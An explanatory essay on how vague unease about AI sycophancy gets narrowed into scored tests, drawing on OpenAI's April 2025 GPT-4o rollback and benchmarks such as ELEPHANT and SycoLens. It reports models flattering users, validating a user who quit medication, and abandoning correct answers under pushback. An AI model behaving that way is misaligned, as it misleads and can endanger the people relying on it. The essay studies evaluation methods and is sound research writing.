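# What is lost when a felt problem with an AI model is narrowed to a scored test

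## How a tester's unease becomes a scored test

A behavioral evaluation tests how an AI model tends to act, rather than what it is able to do. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use these evaluations to check, for example, whether a model flatters people or makes things up. Many are scored tests, with a fixed set of prompts, a rule for marking the replies and a final score. Such a test can start with people who use a model closely and sense that its behavior is wrong before they can say how. A developer then has to turn their complaint into prompts and a marking rule.

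A scored test is useful because a team can rerun it on next month's model, which it can't do with a tester's unease. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the company that makes the Claude models, describes teams without good evaluations as stuck in a loop where they find failures only after release and each fix creates new ones. But a score can cover less than the original complaint, and people can trust the score when they should have trusted the complaint. Three older ideas describe these problems. Construct underrepresentation is a test's failure to cover important parts of the quality it stands for. The streetlight effect is looking where it is easy to look instead of where the thing is likely to be. The McNamara fallacy is deciding by what one can measure and treating the rest as unimportant or nonexistent.

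### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and it finished the next day. By April 27 the company could see that something was wrong. The model had become sycophantic, meaning that it tended to please users at the expense of accuracy or of their own interests. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes a user who mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and was told that it "has potential". Other replies were more alarming. When a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully" (Georgetown Law, *Tech Brief*, 2025).

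Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. On Monday it began a full rollback to an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's short first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and described the replies as "overly supportive but disingenuous". The software developer Simon Willison (2025) found that statement "relatively thin" and much preferred the long postmortem that followed on May 2, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It describes, in more detail than companies usually give, how a model update gets approved.

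The flattery came from the model's training. In one stage, the model writes responses to prompts, and OpenAI rates each response with several reward signals, which stand for things like correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. Training then makes highly rated responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this change and several others had each looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

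OpenAI checked the new version in four ways before launch. Offline evaluations are sets of prompts that cover mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, and OpenAI uses the results to estimate how useful a model will be. Safety evaluations can block a launch, but they dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users and with high-stakes topics such as suicide and health. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but used those tests more to track progress than to block a launch. In an A/B test, a small number of users get the new version, and the company compares their ratings and habits with those of users on the old one. In what OpenAI's staff informally call "vibe checks", experienced model designers talk at length with the model and judge how it feels to use.

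The update generally did well in offline evaluations, including those of behavior, and in an A/B test. According to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, users in the A/B test preferred this version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. Some expert testers had said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy. The company considered whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers" and decided to launch it. A week later, OpenAI wrote that this had been "the wrong call".

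Later accounts may have made the testers' warning sharper than it was. The Decoder, a news site, reported that the vibe check found HH too "sycophantic" and that the team responsible for tone warned against the release. According to the postmortem, however, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for *The New York Times*, gave an account between these two. A member of the tone team told them the team had said HH felt off, and three employees said the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

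Both accounts could be true. OpenAI concedes that its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and they could have done so in a chat channel without the risk appearing as a finding in a test report. Each side also has a reason to prefer its own account, since the company looks less careless if nobody had named the danger and the staff look more perceptive if they had. On either account, the people who decided to launch weighed numbers against an impression, and nobody seems to have given them a name for that impression that they took seriously.

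Oddly, OpenAI had already named and defined the problem. In its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, it told them not to be sycophantic. As quoted by Georgetown Law, a model giving feedback should act like "a firm sounding board", not "a sponge that doles out praise". OpenAI had uneasy testers and a written rule against sycophancy, but no test to connect the two.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even on qualitative evidence and even when A/B results look good. It also promised to give spot checks more weight, improve its offline and A/B tests, consider an opt-in "alpha" phase for users who want to give feedback early, and announce even subtle updates. Nearly three months later, Georgetown Law noted that the company had published only high-level summaries of its fixes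 and had not arranged for anyone outside to verify them. The rollback was also only a partial fix. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had complained publicly that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the restored version was one of them.

### From a feeling to ten items

In a hypothetical case, a tester spends an afternoon talking with a new version of a chatbot about a cover letter, a quarrel with a sister and a plan to invest in a cousin's restaurant. The tester then reports, "It agrees with me too warmly."

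At this point the tester has a holistic judgment, an overall verdict on the model's behavior reached without a fixed list of criteria. It draws on the whole afternoon, including the way the praise piled up, and on a memory of how the previous version would have answered. The six-word complaint already leaves much of that out. The tester may not know whether the agreement was worse about the sister than about the letter, or whether the warmth would have grated if the agreement had been deserved.

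Impressions like this are common, at least among heavy users. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 people, nearly all technical and most of them daily users of AI. It found that 86% had come across a model that "felt" significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. The respondents were volunteers from social media, so the figure is weak evidence about the public, but it suggests that OpenAI's testers were having an ordinary experience.

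A colleague hears the complaint and calls it sycophancy. The name is useful because it connects the complaint to earlier research and ready-made tests, but it also shifts attention from how warmly the model agrees to the agreement itself. The colleague could have called the problem gushing, or eagerness to keep the conversation going, and each of those names would have led to a different test.

Who deals with a problem also depends on what it is called. OpenAI admitted that its process for reviewing general model behavior had been less robust and less formal than its process for the safety risks it tracked, so a worry about "tone and style" went through the weaker process. If the testers had described the same tendency as "this model will tell a sick person to stop treatment", it is hard to believe that the meeting would have gone the same way.

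The colleague now needs to define sycophancy. It is a construct, meaning a quality that a developer wants to measure but nobody can observe directly. People can observe a model's replies, so the definition has to link the construct to something in them. Suppose the colleague writes that a model is sycophantic when it fails to point out a serious flaw in something the user believes, plans or has made. This is clear, and two people could apply it and mostly agree. But it leaves out the warmth, because a model can gush without limit as long as it mentions the flaw. It also leaves out excessive praise for a plan with no serious flaw.

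In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) borrow a four-level scheme from political science that moves from a broad, contested idea to an explicit definition, then to instruments (annotation guidelines, classifiers, scoring rules), and finally to measurements. They argue that machine-learning researchers tend to skip the definition and go straight from the broad idea to the instruments. They cite, for example, two widely used stereotyping benchmarks that give only a high-level definition of a stereotype. Crowdworkers had to rely on their own understandings, which might conflict even on whether a true generalization can be a stereotype.

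Their practical argument for writing the definition down is that outsiders can then object to it. Someone who wants to measure text that demeans social groups might list patterns such as comparing a group to animals or to a disease. People with disabilities could then point out that the list omits calling them "inspirational". This example is relevant to the tester's complaint because the missing pattern sounds friendly. A definition built from obvious offenses tends to omit the pleasant-sounding ones, and few people can spot the gap once the definition exists only as code.

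The colleague writes ten prompts. Four contain a mistaken factual belief, three a financial plan with a hole in it, and three a piece of weak writing that the user is proud of. The choice of items and scoring rule that stand in for a construct is called its operationalization, and this one leaves out most of what happened that afternoon. The colleague omits the quarrel with the sister because it's unclear what a correct reply would be. The build-up is lost because each prompt starts a new conversation. The test also leaves out anything the model remembers about the user, although OpenAI reported that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases. All ten prompts come from a calm person writing in good English.

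The wording of test items can change which model judges prefer. In an experiment by Itzhak and colleagues, language models judged pairs of answers to programming problems from the standpoint of an invented user. When the problems had their original benchmark wording, the judges chose GPT-5.1 over GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller OpenAI model, for a beginner in only 3% of comparisons. After the researchers rewrote the same problems to suit a beginner's context and preferences, the figure was 77%. Neutral paraphrases left it at 6%, so rewording alone did not cause the change. A serious caveat is that human agreement with the judges on the rewritten prompts was low, and part of the shift may reflect the judges' own preferences.

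The same project shows that narrowing is hard to avoid even when the whole aim is to preserve what users feel. From their survey and 40 public model comparisons, the researchers listed qualities that people look for in a reply. For the experiment on single-turn coding problems, they then left out stability and safety, and replaced "friction" and "ambiguity handling" with two narrower qualities. Each change was reasonable for the setting, but a user who had complained about friction would no longer find that complaint reflected in the result.

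**The scoring rule.** In one of the ten items, the user says they are putting their savings into their cousin's restaurant, which does not have a lease yet, and that they think the plan is solid. The reply gets one point if it identifies the missing lease as a risk, and none otherwise. A person, a program or another model may apply the rule, and the three would rarely disagree on one this simple.

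A reply could spend three paragraphs praising this as a brave and beautiful way to stand by one's family, mention in its last line that a lease would be worth sorting out, and earn the point. The tester would still say that it agrees too warmly.

A better rule could catch some of this. In a study that Willison quotes on the weblog, Anthropic used an automatic classifier to look for sycophancy in conversations where people had asked Claude for personal guidance. The classifier checked whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit, and spoke frankly regardless of what the person wanted to hear. The criterion about praise comes close to what the invented tester meant. So a scoring rule does not have to be crude, but someone has to know that praise matters before they can include it.

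Even an exact rule can hide a disagreement. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) studied nine developers who used a tool for building automatic checks. The developers were extracting names from tweets, and all wanted a check against hashtags. One meant that if a tweet contained "#Nike", Nike should not appear in the output at all. Another wanted Nike to appear without the symbol. Both received the same code, which looked for the hashtag character and so matched only the second developer's intention.

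The same study also suggests that scoring can sharpen a judgment, because turning a feeling into a test can help people discover what the feeling was about. The developers needed criteria to grade outputs, but they worked out those criteria while grading. Two of them began by failing any output that contained something other than a proper noun, then decided after seeing more outputs that it was enough if most of the entries were proper nouns. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," one participant said. The researchers call this criteria drift. In the invented case, a person marking the restaurant reply might stop at the last line about the lease, realize that the complaint had been about the three paragraphs before it, and go back to change the definition.

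However, *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), which examined how domain experts and lay users write criteria, found that some themes became less common once people saw actual outputs. The researchers suggest that the examples may have narrowed participants' focus. In the other study, one of the nine developers twice gave an output a bad grade without believing it was bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades. Both studies looked at how people write checks, and neither followed a worry about a model's character all the way to a launch decision. But they make it likely that judgments and criteria influence each other.

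The colleague sets the pass mark at eight out of ten. Any real decision needs some tolerance, but the score doesn't show which items failed. A model that fails to correct two mistaken beliefs about geography scores the same as one that encourages two ruinous investments. Averages hide the same kind of information on a larger scale. Anthropic's classifier found sycophancy in 9% of the guidance conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, and the colleague's ten items cover neither subject.

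With so few items, chance also affects the score. If the ten are drawn at random from all prompts of this kind, a model that replies acceptably to only 60% of such prompts would still score eight or more about one time in six. A model that replies acceptably to 80% would score below eight about one time in three. More items would reduce that error but would not address the missing warmth.

Someone must also decide what happens when a model fails a test. OpenAI had tests for hallucination and deception before April 2025, but a failing score could rarely stop a launch. A Georgetown Law brief pointed out that the company has not disclosed the benchmarks it uses to decide on a release, and left open what performance threshold the April update had to meet.

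### Coverage, weight and attention

The invented model scores nine out of ten, but the tester still thinks it agrees too warmly. Something may have been lost in any of three ways, and each needs a different remedy.

The test may not cover what the tester noticed. At OpenAI, the offline evaluations were not "broad or deep enough" to catch sycophancy, and the A/B test lacked the right signals. Better items and rules can at least partly fix this gap, and the sycophancy evaluations that OpenAI promised were a fix of this kind.

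Decision-makers may also give the tester's view too little weight, even when they all know the test is incomplete. OpenAI's decision-makers had heard the unease before launch, but they went with the positive signals from users, who tend to like agreeable answers. More test items would not have settled how much an unexplained objection should count against a good result. The promise to block launches on qualitative evidence addresses that problem, but it doesn't specify how strong the evidence has to be.

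Finally, testers may notice less once there is a sycophancy score. They may start to look for the kind of reply that fails the ten items, or stop looking because the problem seems to be handled. Early access for volunteers would bring in people with a fresh view, but it would not keep experienced testers alert. The April 2025 episode offers no evidence either way, because OpenAI had no sycophancy score for launches at the time.

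## Construct underrepresentation: the parts of a problem a test leaves out

In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), the psychologist Samuel Messick described two ways a test score can mislead. The test can be "too narrow", which Messick called construct underrepresentation, or it can be "too broad" and pick up things outside the construct. He called the second problem construct-irrelevant variance, where variance means the differences between scores. A history exam written in difficult prose has this second problem, because students who know their history but read poorly lose marks.

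The restaurant item in the invented sycophancy test could have both problems. It is too narrow because it ignores the praise. If the grader is a program that searches for the word "lease", it would also give the point to a cheerful reply like "No lease yet, so you can pick any spot you like!" and deny it to a reply warning that the cousin has nowhere to cook. Those marks would depend on vocabulary and have little to do with sycophancy. Messick thought that every assessment has both problems to some degree.

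Whether a test measures something irrelevant or leaves out something relevant also depends on how its makers define the construct. In Messick's example, skill at communicating mathematical ideas may be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but it is part of the broader "mathematical power" in American teaching standards. Similarly, a sycophancy score that rises with warmth is measuring something irrelevant if sycophancy means agreeing with falsehoods, but a score that ignores warmth is incomplete if sycophancy means pleasing users at their own expense.

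Real sycophancy tests have irrelevant variance too. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) audits SycEval, a benchmark in which a scripted user disputes the model's answer. The script varies the timing and strength of the objection together, so it is hard to tell which one changed the model's answer.

Auditors can find a flaw like this by holding the timing fixed, or rewording the items, and checking whether the score changes. Underrepresentation is harder to find because the missing replies never enter the data, so a test that includes no quarrels with sisters gives auditors no odd results about them to notice.

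### One form out of eight

Suppose a fault takes eight forms, each with equally frequent occasions to appear, and the model shows each form on 30% of its occasions. The developer tests for only one form, and retraining cuts its rate to 6%. The developer can truthfully report that the measured fault has fallen by 80%. But the other seven forms are still at 30%, so the overall rate for users has fallen only from 30% to (6 + 7 × 30) / 8, or 27%.

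The problem in this example comes from treating the tested form as representative of all eight. The items are good, the grader is perfect, and the 6% is correct.

The new overall rate depends on two things that the test can't measure: the share of real occasions that take the tested form (*w*, one eighth here) and the fraction of the improvement that carries over to the untested forms (*t*, zero in the example). In percent, the rate is 30 − 24 × [*w* + (1 − *w*) × *t*]. If half of the improvement carries over, the overall rate falls to 16.5%. If none carries over but the tested form makes up 70% of real occasions, it falls to 13.2%. Retraining could also make the other forms worse, and a rise of about three and a half percentage points in each of the seven would cancel the gain. In all these cases, the developer would still measure 6% on the test.

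A narrow test can be a reasonable guide to a fault when it covers the fault's most common form, or when the different forms rise and fall together. Researchers have enough results to start checking whether either is true of sycophancy.

### Where the sycophancy tests are

In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers on AI sycophancy published from 2023 to 2026. They sorted the behaviors in these papers by what the model defers to and by whether it does so openly or through framing, omission and tone. The model can defer to the user's position (a checkable claim or an opinion) or to the user as a person (their traits or feelings), which gives eight categories in all. The table shows how many papers cover each category, and a paper can count in several.

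| | Checkable claims | Opinions | User's traits | User's feelings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 44 | 30 | 12 | 11 |
| Implicit | 11 | 16 | 1 | 5 |

Tests most often cover cases where a model gives up a correct answer in favor of the user's error. They least often cover cases where it flatters the user's abilities without open praise, for example by holding a proud author's chapter to a lower standard without saying so. This is partly because the first kind is easier to score. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) cites scale, objectivity and precedent as its reasons for scoring agreement by keyword.

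The invented tester objected mainly to warmth and heavy praise. In the table, warmth falls under the user's feelings and praise under the user's traits, and far fewer papers cover either one than cover caving on facts. The restaurant item scores a different behavior, since the model loses its point for not mentioning a flaw in a plan, which falls under implicit deference to a position.

These counts describe what researchers have studied, which may differ a lot from what models do. Nobody has measured how often each kind of sycophancy comes up in ordinary use, so *w* for the 44-paper cell is unknown. Most harmful sycophancy could be caving on facts. That seems unlikely given how many people ask chatbots for advice and emotional support, but the table alone doesn't rule it out. Myra Cheng and Lujain Ibrahim, who co-wrote the taxonomy, also helped make a benchmark for the neglected behaviors,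 so they have some stake in the claim that older tests are too narrow.

That benchmark, ELEPHANT, provides the most striking evidence for the claim. Gemini was the least sycophantic of eleven models on ELEPHANT but the most sycophantic of three on SycEval, which tests whether models give in when users dispute their answers.

### How ELEPHANT scores social sycophancy

Many questions that people bring to chatbots have no answer key, so *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "face", the self-image a person wants to keep up in front of others. It defines social sycophancy as protecting the user's face too much, and it measures four kinds. Validation means reassuring users that their feelings and views are right. Indirectness means hedging where the model could give clear guidance. Framing means accepting a doubtful premise in the user's question.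 Moral sycophancy means taking the side of whoever is telling the story.

For validation, indirectness and framing, another language model, GPT-4o, marks the behavior as present or absent in each reply. The score is the tested model's rate minus the human rate on the same prompts, so zero means the model does it as often as people do. On 3,027 requests for advice, the models validated the user in 72% of replies on average, compared with 22% for people, which gives a score of 0.50. The models were indirect in 84% of replies, compared with 21% for people, and accepted the user's framing in 88%, compared with 60%.

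Cheng and colleagues also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. They chose posts where readers had decided the writer was at fault. A third set contains 3,777 statements with an unsupported assumption, such as "I think my partner doesn't care about me". These statements have no human replies, so the researchers set the comparison rate at 50%.

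The test for moral sycophancy uses 1,591 conflicts, each told once by the person Reddit readers had cleared and once by the other party. GPT-4o wrote the other party's version. The model says only whether the writer is in the wrong, and it counts as sycophantic if it clears both sides. On average, the models cleared both sides in 48% of pairs. This design controls for one source of irrelevant variance, because a model with unusual moral views might disagree with Reddit about who was at fault but would still have to blame at least one side.

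Three people labeled 450 examples to check the automatic grader, GPT-4o, which matched their majority verdict at least 83% of the time on each kind of behavior. Scores changed little when other models did the grading.

Gemini's reversal is not clear-cut. Coming last out of three is weaker evidence than coming first out of eleven, and ELEPHANT tested one version, Gemini 1.5 Flash. Its good result also came mostly from some parts of the benchmark. On the Reddit posts, it validated users about as often as people did and accepted their framing less often. But on ordinary advice questions, it validated users 52 percentage points more often than people did, slightly above the average for all eleven models. A developer who tested only validation on advice questions would have missed Gemini's good result.

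Other models also compared differently on factual and social sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues note that earlier work found the small Llama-8B twice as sycophantic about facts as the larger Llama-70B, though the two have similar social sycophancy scores. GPT-5, which OpenAI launched as less sycophantic, also scored high for sycophancy on parts of ELEPHANT. These cases make it doubtful that a test of caving on facts can stand in for tests of other kinds of sycophancy.

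Cheng and colleagues tried several ways to reduce social sycophancy. One was to use versions of Llama that other researchers had tuned for truthfulness and that were already known to be less sycophantic about facts. That improvement carried over in part to the larger model but not to the smaller one. On advice questions, the tuned Llama-8B had a validation score of 0.56, hardly different from the ordinary model's 0.59. The tuned Llama-70B did much better on validation, at 0.18 instead of 0.56, but two of the four behaviors barely changed. Its framing score moved only from 0.30 to 0.28, and it still told both sides they were not at fault in 62% of moral conflicts, down from 67%.

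The researchers also trained Llama-8B directly, using pairs of replies with one marked as better. Training against validation lowered its validation score on advice questions from 0.59 to −0.12, so it validated users less often than people do. Indirectness, which this training didn't target, fell from 0.73 to 0.36. Framing fell only from 0.30 to 0.27, a difference that means little because the later scores come from a smaller, held-out set of questions. Training against framing didn't help either, leaving that score at 0.32.

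The eight-form calculation assumed no transfer. That assumption was too pessimistic for transfer between validation and indirectness, but about right for transfer between validation and framing. A developer who looked only at the validation score could not have known which case applied.

Simple instructions worked badly when Cheng and colleagues used them to reduce sycophancy. Models told to be less validating or less indirect dropped the behavior even where it was appropriate. When the instructions added "when it is appropriate to do so", models tended to apply them to nearly every prompt or almost none. GPT-4o went from accepting users' framing more often than people do to accepting it far less often, while its validation score rose from 0.56 to 0.71. Rewriting the user's story in the third person reduced validation somewhat but left most models highly sycophantic.

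ELEPHANT's grader marks each behavior only as present or absent, so a single "that's understandable" counts as much as three gushing paragraphs. The invented tester complained that the model agreed *too warmly*, but ELEPHANT would record only that the model was warm, not whether it was too warm. The prompts are in English, and the human replies reflect the habits of Reddit users. Each prompt also gets only one reply, so the test misses sycophancy that can build up over a longer exchange. Ye and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude was sycophantic in 18% of guidance conversations where the user pushed back, compared with 9% of those where the user did not.

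How users phrase things also matters. *SyPS* (2026) measures how models respond when users sound confident or distressed, or seem to want reassurance. It concludes that tests with one neutral prompt may underestimate the risk in real use, because real users rarely describe their situation neutrally. The invented test has this gap because all ten of its items come from a calm person.

A test can also elicit part of a construct and then leave it out of the score. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) describes an older test of agreement with opinions, in which a user gives their background and beliefs and asks the model to pick one of two stances. The test filters out replies that take no clear stance, although ELEPHANT treats that kind of vagueness as a form of sycophancy. A model that learned to give evasive replies would look no worse on the opinion test, because those replies would be excluded.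 *Don't Blame The Preferences* runs the opinion test alongside ELEPHANT and a test of pushback, which at least makes such a difference between tests visible.

### Two kinds of pushback

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, found that tests may disagree with one another even within a single, well-studied type of sycophancy. Their method, SycoLens, replays a short conversation in which a model has already answered a question, adds one line from the user, and asks for the answer again. A control replay omits only that line. The effect of the line is how much more often the answer changes with it than without it. Huang and Zhang ran about 760,000 of these replays on eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

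In most of the work, the model judged whether the narrator's action in each of 240 short moral stories was wrong or acceptable. In some replays the user stated the opposite opinion, and in others the user disputed the answer without offering a view. Both would fall in the same cell of Ye and colleagues' table (explicit deference on a matter of opinion), and many people would treat them as the same test.

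The models' rankings under stated opinions were almost unrelated to their rankings under civil disputes. A rank correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The average correlation was 0.82 among the three strengths of stated opinion and 0.88 among the three civil ways of disputing an answer, but −0.01 between an opinion and a dispute. GPT-5 mini changed its answer 38 percentage points more often when the user stated the opposite view fairly confidently, but only 5 points more often under a mild dispute. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer 3 points more often under the opinion and 15 points more often under the dispute.

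The correlation rests on ten models because GPT-6 Astra joined the study after the main tests were fixed. Each kind of pressure was a single sentence. The margin of error, from −0.06 to 0.21, accounts for the choice of stories but not the choice of models. Still, the gap between the two kinds of pushback appeared again with 80 new stories and reworded lines. A company that tested models only against stated opinions could pick Sonnet 4.6 over GPT-5 mini even though its users mostly say "I'm not sure about that", which the test didn't cover.

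A test made up mostly of easy stories will also underrepresent the cases where a user's opinion has the greatest effect. The models changed their answers far more often on stories where their own judgment was divided, meaning that they gave mixed answers when asked repeatedly. Claude Sonnet 5 moved 25.5 percentage points on average, but 92 points on the ten stories where it was most divided.

SycoLens also found irrelevant variance. When Huang and Zhang asked for a yes or no instead of a free reply, the rankings under the two kinds of pushback became more similar, with a correlation between 0.34 and 0.65 depending on how they handled the wording. But pressure also made several models more likely to answer "no" regardless of the question. If a question is phrased so that giving in means saying "no", that tendency looks like sycophancy.

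A more basic problem is that changing an answer can be the right thing to do. On a set of arithmetic problems with known answers, Sonnet 4.6 often responded to pushback by redoing the calculation. When faced with a fairly confident opposing opinion, it changed wrong answers more often than right ones, by 51 percentage points. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed right answers more often than wrong ones, by 16.5 points, and usually showed no new work. Counting every changed answer as giving in misses this difference. A developer who trained a model to lower that count could end up with one that ignores pushback even when its answer is wrong.

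### Starting from how sycophancy looks to people

None of these tests asks people whether they find a model sycophantic. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025), a review of the field's methods, found only one study in its sample that used human raters, and they judged the model's overall performance. The review warns that automated tests may miss some of the ways models seek approval.

In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) tried to fill this gap with the methods psychologists use for personality questionnaires. They used research papers and dictionary definitions to list nine aspects of sycophancy: agreement, lack of disagreement, uncritical evaluation, deference to authority, hedging, inauthenticity, obsequiousness, over-affiliation and excitement. They then wrote 30 statements to cover these aspects. Across three studies, 877 people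 read a conversation and rated how well each statement described the chatbot.

Eight statements remained, in three groups. Uncritical Agreement covers whether the chatbot supported the user's view, disagreed or questioned assumptions. Obsequiousness covers flattery, eagerness to please and trying to get into the user's good graces. Excitement covers enthusiasm for the conversation. The scale comes closer to the invented tester's complaint than any other test here because people rate each statement from 1 to 5, so a chatbot that is somewhat too eager gets a different score from one that is very much too eager.

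Even this attempt at breadth left things out. Rehani and colleagues consulted dictionaries that repeatedly describe a sycophant's praise as insincere. But the statements about sincerity and naturalness gave erratic results in the statistical analysis, so the researchers removed them to make the scale more stable. The final version also has no separate statement about hedging, which ELEPHANT treats as one of its four main behaviors. Both omissions may be reasonable. For example, readers of a transcript might have no good way to judge whether a chatbot is sincere. But an aspect of sycophancy can matter even if people can't rate it consistently, and a statistical rule for choosing statements won't ensure that it stays in the scale.

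The scale clearly separates chatbots told to flatter from chatbots told to challenge the user. This is an easy test because the two differ by design, and it doesn't show whether the scale could have caught the milder change in tone that bothered OpenAI's testers. Three language models applied the scale to 838 conversations and separated the two kinds of chatbot even more sharply than people did. Using models as raters makes the scale cheap to use, but their sharper separation of such obvious cases doesn't show that they share people's judgment in close ones.

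A single total from this scale would also mix traits people like with traits they dislike. Participants trusted a chatbot less when it seemed obsequious and more when it seemed excited. They also tended to see more sycophantic chatbots as more empathetic. A developer who trains a model to lower its total may remove enthusiasm that users welcome and leave some of the flattery in place.

### When the claim is as narrow as the test

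A defender of SycEval could object that it tests whether a model abandons its answers under challenge, and that it leaves nothing out if its users claim to measure only that.

Messick would have agreed with much of this. He argued that validity belongs to the meaning of a score and the actions people base on it, not to the test itself. Shepard (2016), a scholar of educational testing, likewise argues that researchers should validate a test for particular uses. On this view, a test underrepresents a construct only once someone makes a claim about that construct. In the eight-form example, the 6% is a valid measure of one form of the fault, and it becomes misleading only when the developer says that the fault as a whole has fallen by 80%.

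This is a good defense of narrow tests, but it strictly limits how the scores can be used. An honest claim about Sonnet 4.6 based on SycoLens would have to mention stated opinions, moral stories and free replies, because changing any of them could change the result. But people want scores for broader purposes. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) points out that users and policymakers want to know whether a system can do mathematics, and care about a particular benchmark only as evidence of that. Similarly, a company deciding whether to launch a chatbot needs to know how it will behave with users, and a narrow score can be only part of the case for launching.

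Kearns is hopeful that many imperfect benchmarks together can give a better estimate than any one of them, since their separate errors should average out. Averaging helps with errors that differ from test to test, but not with an omission that the tests share. If ten teams each test the same one form out of eight, they will all report about 6%, and their agreement will look like strong confirmation. Statistical models can do more than average, but they can estimate an untested behavior only if it rises and falls with the tested ones. The ELEPHANT and SycoLens results show that this is a risky assumption for sycophancy.

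### When the word may not name one thing

The other, more basic objection is that people may use the word "sycophancy" for several unrelated behaviors. If they do, a test can't leave out part of sycophancy, because sycophancy isn't one thing with parts.

Ye and colleagues' survey gives this some support. They asked 106 researchers, 47 of whom had written papers in their review, to rate 24 behaviors from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Although 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current AI systems, the researchers disagreed a great deal about what it is. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the reliability of a single expert's ratings was only 0.184, while the reliability of the average over all 106 was 0.960. This difference between single and averaged ratings also matters for panels of testers.

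On average, experts called a model's deference to the user's position sycophantic whether it was open (1.13) or subtle (1.20). They called deference to the user as a person sycophantic mainly when it was open. Unwarranted praise scored 1.74, but deferential language scored only 0.21. Some of the subtle behaviors were very mild, such as a generally positive tone or mirroring the user's writing style, which may have lowered the average. Even so, the survey suggests that if the invented tester had brought the complaint about warmth to a group of experts, many would have said it wasn't sycophancy.

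Evidence also comes from inside the models. Ye and colleagues describe an experiment in which Daniel Vennemeyer (a member of their team) and others adjusted a model's internal activity to turn sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise up or down separately. This should have been difficult if one common tendency produced both.

Rehani and colleagues' results point the other way. In their second study, a general factor common to all eight statements accounted for about 70% of the variation in total scores, and in the third for about 61%. They take this as a sign of one underlying construct with three distinct parts. But the chatbots in these two studies were instructed either to be agreeable and flattering or to challenge the user. Such instructions make agreement and flattery rise and fall together, so they may account for some of the general factor. It is still unclear whether models without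 such instructions have a single sycophantic tendency.

A developer doesn't need the answer. Messick noted that test makers can set the boundaries of what they measure by studying what people do in a job or field, and that the tasks they choose should reflect how important each part is in practice. For a chatbot, this means starting with a list of the ways its replies could harm or mislead users, whether or not they have a common cause. A California bill, SB 1119, takes a related approach. Ye and colleagues report that it defines "excessively sycophantic" behavior by its likely effect on a user's autonomy and choices. They object that the bill doesn't specify which behaviors have that effect, which a developer's list would need to do.

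With such a list, a team can report a separate result for each behavior, as Huang and Zhang recommend reporting the kind of pushback and the direction of each change alongside any rate of changed answers. This takes more work, and Messick warned that long, realistic tasks leave less time to cover many kinds of task. A team that spends a week testing hour-long conversations about family quarrels will cover fewer topics than one that runs thousands of one-line prompts. A team reporting separate results must also decide how much flattery to accept in return for fewer factual errors, a choice that goes unnoticed when it is built into a single score.

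If the eight forms in the calculation are really separate faults, the overall rate of 27% means very little, because the model still shows seven of them 30% of the time.

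## The streetlight effect: testing what is easy to score

In *The Conduct of Inquiry* (1964), a book on method in the behavioral sciences, the philosopher Abraham Kaplan told a story about a drunkard who drops his house key and searches for it under a lamp some distance away, because it's lighter there. Kaplan called this "the principle of the drunkard's search". He aimed it partly at fellow philosophers, who analyzed tidy reconstructions of scientific reasoning instead of the reasoning scientists actually use, but he thought it also applied to much of behavioral science. In *Joke*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, Garson O'Toole (2013) traced the joke back to the *Boston Herald* of May 24, 1924, where a man who lost a two-dollar bill on Atlantic Avenue looks for it in Copley Square.

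Later writers call this the streetlight effect. Searching where it is easy to look makes sense if the key probably fell there, but the drunkard's search is absurd because he knows it didn't. Developers rarely know that much about a fault in a model, but they often have a hint. The tester in the invented example complained of warmth after an afternoon that included a quarrel with a sister, but the colleague wrote test items about factual errors, investments and weak prose.

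Construct underrepresentation is a property of a finished test, while the streetlight effect is about how people choose what to test. Either can occur without the other. A team that picks its items at random from real conversations could miss a rare kind of flattery by chance, and its test would then underrepresent sycophancy even though nobody had favored the easy cases. Or ten teams could all choose to test caving on facts because it is easy to score. Each test could be sound and claim to measure nothing else, but nobody would be studying flattery. The uneven spread of sycophancy research suggests that something like this has happened.

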